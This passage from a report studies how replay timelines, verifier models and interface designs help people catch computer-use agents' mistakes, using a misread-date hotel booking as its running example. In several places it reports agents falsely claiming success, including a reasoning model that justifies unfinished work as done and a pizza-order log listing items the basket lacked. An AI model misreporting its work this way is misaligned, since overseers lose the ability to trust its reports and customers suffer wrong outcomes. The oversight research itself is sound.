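| 48 s | Chooses a room | Opens the guest form |
| 64 s | Enters the customer's name and clicks "Continue" | Displays a summary with the dates 10–11 May |
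| 80 s | Clicks "Confirm booking" | Displays a booking number |
| 96 s | Tells the customer that the room is booked for the night before the meeting | Nothing |

Real agents make mistakes like this. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's Operator had to find used Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012 but set the range to 2001 to 2012. The website accepted the range because it was valid input.

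The hotel's replay begins at 16 seconds, after the model has misread the date. The hotel's staff don't know when the meeting is, so they couldn't find the mistake even if they watched the visit without skipping. The customer could find it in a recording from the agent's side that includes the invitation.

The table applies the devices from earlier sections to the parts of the visit they could record.

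| Device | What the viewer gets | Does it point to the wrong date? |
|---|---|---|
| rrweb's fast-forward | About 5.3 seconds for each 16-second wait between actions | Only if the viewer reads the summary and knows the right date |
| Hotjar's icons | Marks for page openings, clicks and text entry | No |
| LogRocket's red lines | None | No |
| Mouseflow's friction score | 0 points | No |
| Contentsquare's frustration signals | Pauses of more than ten seconds without clicks or hovers | No, because the model's speed causes the pauses |

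Staff who investigated Contentsquare's signals might try to simplify a form that had caused no trouble.

#### Where the mistake begins and where it takes effect

The mistake begins in the first wait, when the model misreads the invitation. It takes effect at 80 seconds, when the agent confirms the booking. Until then, the agent could have gone back and changed the date without harming the customer.

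*AgentRx* (2026) shows how to find where such a mistake begins. Three annotators marked every failed step in a run and then identified the critical one, which they defined as the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover. In the booking, the critical failure is the decision to reserve 10 May. A viewer who sees only the browser would place the mistake at 32 seconds, when the agent enters the date, and might wrongly suspect the hotel's date picker.

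*AgentAtlas* (2026) proposes separate labels for the kind of mistake and its impact. The booking would be labeled a misread observation with a wrong final result. The same misreading would have little impact if the customer had only asked for typical hotel prices. An impact label could help a player rank mistakes by impact, which a click count can't do.

The summary page at 64 seconds gave the agent a last chance to compare the dates with the invitation. Agents rarely seem to use such chances. Every model in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

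A viewer could trace the mistake backwards from the confirmation, which contains "10 May". A text search for that date in the agent's record would lead to the model's first decision, next to an invitation containing "05/11". The search would take seconds if the record included the model's reasoning. It would work less well if the model had written the date in another format, or if the record contained only screenshots.

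### When the ordinary signals are enough

Marks for visible trouble would work very well for some agents. *WebSight* (2025) describes an agent that works from what is visible on the screen and had ten minutes for each task. It failed 16 tasks, 15 of them by running out of time. In some of those, it kept clicking a button and going back. In others, it couldn't hit small buttons or understand icons. It gave answers for 35 tasks, and 34 were correct. With results like these, a reviewer who looked only at loops and time-outs would miss one failure, the wrong answer.

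That agent is more than a year old, and its tendency to run out of time rather than give a wrong answer isn't typical of the agents in the other studies. But its loops aren't unusual. Even GPT-5.5, which had the fewest loops in *OSWorld 2.0*, looped in more than half of its runs. So removing marks for errors and unresponsive clicks from an agent's timeline would be a mistake.

Skipping model waits also makes sense when the page stays the same. The player could show the model's reasoning as text instead. In the booking, one sentence about the night of 10 May would be far more useful than 16 seconds showing an open email.

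But some pages change during a wait. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a promotional pop-up kept moving around a travel website. The agent saw the close button in a screenshot, but by the time it clicked, the pop-up had moved. A player that removed the wait would make the agent seem to click at random. The dead click rule might not flag the click, because the pop-up's movement could count as a response from the page.

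In another task, involving purchase orders, a manager posted new rules in a chat while the agent was reading another request, and later changed the budget and the approved supplier. Opus 4.7 missed one of the approvals. A player should mark any message that arrives during a wait, because otherwise the viewer can't tell whether the agent ignored the new rule or acted before it was posted.

Reasoning text also has limits as evidence. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it acts, had the highest false success rate in one set of tests, at 79%. It tended to use its reasoning to justify the claim that it had finished, not to check that claim. Reviewers can use the text to find an assumption such as "the meeting is on 11 May", but they shouldn't rely on a confident statement that the booking is correct.

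### What recorders for agents display

Several companies rent out browsers for agents, and they design their recorders for developers who want to know why a run failed. Some use rrweb and others use video.

Browserbase's *Introducing the Session Replay API* describes a video timeline with network requests and console messages beside it. The company originally used rrweb because page logs were cheaper to store than video, but it says this "constantly broke" and customers stopped trusting the replays. Switching to video makes sense for its customers, who need to see what the agent saw. Even at the fastest listed playback speed, four times normal, an hour-long run would take 15 minutes to watch without jumping ahead.

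Hyperbrowser gives customers rrweb recordings and sample code for playing them in rrweb's player. The sample sets no option for idle time, so the player's defaults apply to model waits. Cloudflare also produces rrweb recordings, with a separate log for each tab. If the agent opened the invitation and the hotel's website in different tabs, they would be in different logs, and a viewer who watched only the hotel's tab would miss the source of the mistake.

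OpenHands' *Browser Session Recording* describes another use of rrweb, for debugging and auditing an agent's work in the browser.

#### Steel's timeline

Steel's *Agent Traces* comes closest to the marked timelines of session replay products. It puts coloured ticks on a video's progress bar for clicks, typing, page openings, submissions, errors and other events. A list beside the video has a row for each activity, and clicking a row jumps to that moment. Pauses longer than ten seconds, which is also rrweb's default threshold, appear as rows such as "idle 23s". This handles model waits well because the viewer can skip a wait and still see that it happened.

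Steel combines low-level events to keep the list short. Typing becomes a single row with the field's name and the number of characters. In the booking, the right date and the wrong one could both appear as ten characters in the date field. The viewer would have to watch the video to tell them apart.

Steel combines two clicks on the same element within half a second into a double-click. *Why we built Agent Traces* (Wilson and Ryu, 2026) explains that this is meant to show intent. But if an agent quickly clicks a "+" button twice, it adds two more kettles to the customer's order, while the row suggests a single gesture. Steel keeps the original events, so a careful viewer could still check what each click did.

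Steel emphasises that its timeline records what happened in the browser rather than what the agent claimed. This helps viewers catch false reports. If an agent says it sent a form but the timeline shows no submission, the viewer has good reason to doubt the agent. But a form sent with the wrong date still appears as a submission, with nothing to warn the viewer of the error.

Wilson and Ryu acknowledge that the timeline can't show whether the agent meant to click something or whether the run worked. They plan to add the agent's intent, and they want agents to report whether each run succeeded. Those reports would be a weak basis for a mark because agents often claim success after failing.

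Their idea of comparing several runs of the same task is more promising. If the agent picks 4 November in three runs and 10 May in the fourth, the difference is worth marking. Each run would have to stop before the final confirmation, because otherwise the agent would book four rooms. The comparison would also miss the mistake if the agent misread the invitation the same way in every run.

#### Model calls beside the picture

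Laminar's *Session replay for browser agents* describes a recording synchronised with model calls, tool calls and browser steps. A tool call is the model's request for software to do something, such as open a page. For the booking, this design is better than a list of clicks alone because the viewer could stop at the invitation and open the model call that followed it.

Other tools omit the visual recording. OpenAI's *Tracing* displays model responses, tool calls and work that one agent passes to another, with the inputs, outputs, duration and status of each step. A preview version of Cloudflare's documentation uses "session replay" for a similar record of messages, reasoning and tool calls. Cloudflare's dashboard also counts tokens, which helps customers estimate a run's cost.

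| Tool | Visual record | What accompanies it |
|---|---|---|
| Browserbase | Video | Network requests and console messages |
| Steel | Video | Browser actions, submissions, errors and idle periods |
| Cloudflare, browser recording | Page rebuilt from a log | Mouse, keyboard and navigation events |
| Laminar | Browser recording | Model calls, tool calls and browser steps |
| OpenAI | None | Model responses, tool calls, duration and status |

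Duration and token counts can point to steps where a model struggled, but a model can choose the wrong date as quickly as the right one. A step's status can also mislead. Every step in the booking could be marked "completed" because each tool did what the model requested.

### Marks for steps with consequences

A player for agents could give special marks to steps that spend money, send a message, delete something, change a record or share data. The booking would have one such mark, at 80 seconds. A viewer who jumped to a few seconds before it would see the summary page with the wrong dates.

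Agent developers already classify some of these steps so that the agent can ask for permission. *Fara-1.5* (2026) defines eight types of "critical point", a step at which the agent should pause and consult the user. When its developers select runs for training, they reject any that pass a critical point without approval. A replay vendor could use a similar classification to place marks, even in runs where the agent never asked for permission.

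Detecting the steps is harder than detecting clicks. Steel's tick for submissions is a useful start, but submitting a search form also produces one. The booking could have submission ticks at 32, 64 and 80 seconds, with only the last one committing the customer to anything. Software could use the button's label or the resulting page to tell them apart, but it would sometimes fail, for example when a button that places an order is labelled only "Continue".

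Some consequential edits involve no submission. Many spreadsheets and calendars save every change immediately, so an agent can move the wrong appointment by dragging it. Other actions happen outside a web page. Terminal commands made up 24.7% of actions in *OSWorld 2.0*, compared with 27.4% for clicks. The player would need to read commands and direct requests, as well as browser events, to mark deletions made outside a page.

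#### Showing what changed

A mark that says only "booking confirmed" gives the viewer a place to look but no reason to suspect a mistake. The correct booking would have the same mark. The player could do much more by displaying the submitted values beside the instruction and the information the agent relied on:

| Instruction | Source | Submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Night before the meeting | Invitation: 05/11 | 10–11 May |

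The customer would probably notice the wrong month at once. The player could show the file name for a deletion, and the recipient and text for a message. If two customers had the same name, a wrong record would still be hard to spot unless the player also showed an address or account number.

In a long task, an agent that updates 200 customer records would produce 200 marks, and few people would check them all. Grouping similar changes and highlighting the unusual ones would help, though an error that affected every record equally wouldn't stand out.

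#### Marking what didn't happen

Omissions need a different rule because they leave no event to mark. The software could compare the agent's final report with its actions. If the agent reports "I have emailed the invoice" but the record contains no sent message, the player could put a warning beside the claim. This should catch many cases like those in AppWorld, where agents only looked up information before claiming success. It wouldn't catch the hotel booking, because the agent did book a room.

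Zhang's results suggest another mark that is easy to compute, for pages that arrive without their content. Simple checks, such as the length of the text and whether the site redirected the request to its home page, detected 86% of the unusable responses that people had reviewed, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Viewers who saw the mark would know that the agent's next decision may be based on incomplete information.

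#### Letting a model judge the run

Another approach, presented in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), is to have a second model compare the whole run with the instruction. Their system first turns the task into a list of criteria, without seeing what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, looks for unrequested actions such as buying a warranty, and identifies the steps where the agent failed.

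The researchers compared the system's verdicts with human judgments on two sets of runs, one of 140 and one of 106. The system wrongly accepted 1% of failed runs in the first set and 8% in the second, and wrongly rejected 32% and 31% of successful ones. If a company had 100 runs and 20 of them failed, then at the second set's rates the system would flag about 18 of the failures and 25 of the successes. Staff would review about 43 runs instead of 100 and miss about two failures.

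That is a useful saving, although more than half of the flags would be wrong. The rates come from one fairly small agent doing web tasks and could be quite different elsewhere. They also measure verdicts on whole runs, while a timeline mark has to be at the right step. The judge could miss the booking mistake if, like the agent, it read 05/11 as 11 May.

People can agree on whether an agent's action fits its task when they have enough context. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), annotators judged each action using the user's task, the history of the run, and screenshots from before and after the action. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that a mark for unrequested actions could have a fairly clear standard. But the paper's categories cover malicious instructions, unintended harm and irrelevant behaviour, and entering the wrong date in the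 right field doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

### Do better displays help reviewers?

People miss agents' mistakes even when the evidence is available. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each. The first used Magentic-UI, an agent that lists its steps alongside screenshots and asks for approval before irreversible actions. Participants could inspect its work and intervene.

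One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant tried to order a pizza with two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

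The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. One was a flowchart of the agent's process, and another was a written explanation with its statements linked to screenshots. The third, called Specification, listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Display | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments when the agent was right | Average time per task |
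|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Specification had the best results but took the longest. The researchers prepared the displays by hand and used different tasks for each design, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Still, the result supports showing "05/11 means 11 May" as an assumption beside the booking. A flowchart would show that the agent read the invitation, searched for a room and booked one. That process sounds reasonable, and participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the process was reasonable.

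In the third study, a revised interface based on Specification helped people find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Accuracy barely changed, with a difference of 0.18. When people using the revised interface missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the original, by 0.85 standard deviations. With only 12 participants, all these estimates are uncertain, but the increase in misplaced confidence is worrying. A clear timeline could have the same effect if viewers took the absence of warning marks as proof that the run went well.

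Rosset and colleagues found that a specific warning can change how people judge an agent's run. After annotators had judged runs on their own, they saw the system's verdict and reasoning and changed 16.6% of their judgments about whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers attribute this to failures the annotators had missed. Some annotators may also have deferred to the system, so the figure is probably an upper limit on how often the warnings revealed real failures.

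*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents. The method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. A mark may therefore lead someone to a mistake without enabling them to correct it. *HANSEL* (2026) tested, with 14 participants, interactive evidence for checking web agents' answers. Both versions of its interface included the agent's steps, so the study compared ways of presenting evidence, not timelines with and without marks.

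#### Measuring whether marks coincide with mistakes

None of these studies measured how often an agent's mistakes coincide with timeline marks. Researchers could measure this by applying each product's rules to runs in which people have already labelled the failed steps, then counting how many of those steps fall close to a mark.

They would also need to allow for chance, because a timeline with enough marks will have one near almost everything. If a run lasts *T* seconds and has *m* marks, each covering a window of *w* seconds that doesn't overlap with the others, the marked share of the timeline is:

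$$c = \frac{m \times w}{T}$$

In a 20-minute run, 60 click marks with ten-second windows would cover half the timeline, so about half of all mistakes would fall near a mark even if the marks were placed at random. Three marks for consequences, with the same windows, would cover only 2.5%. If half the mistakes fell within those windows, that would be 20 times as many as expected by chance.

The researchers should count the steps where mistakes begin separately from the steps where they take effect. In the hotel booking, a mark on "Confirm booking" falls on the step where the mistake takes effect, more than a minute after the model misread the date.
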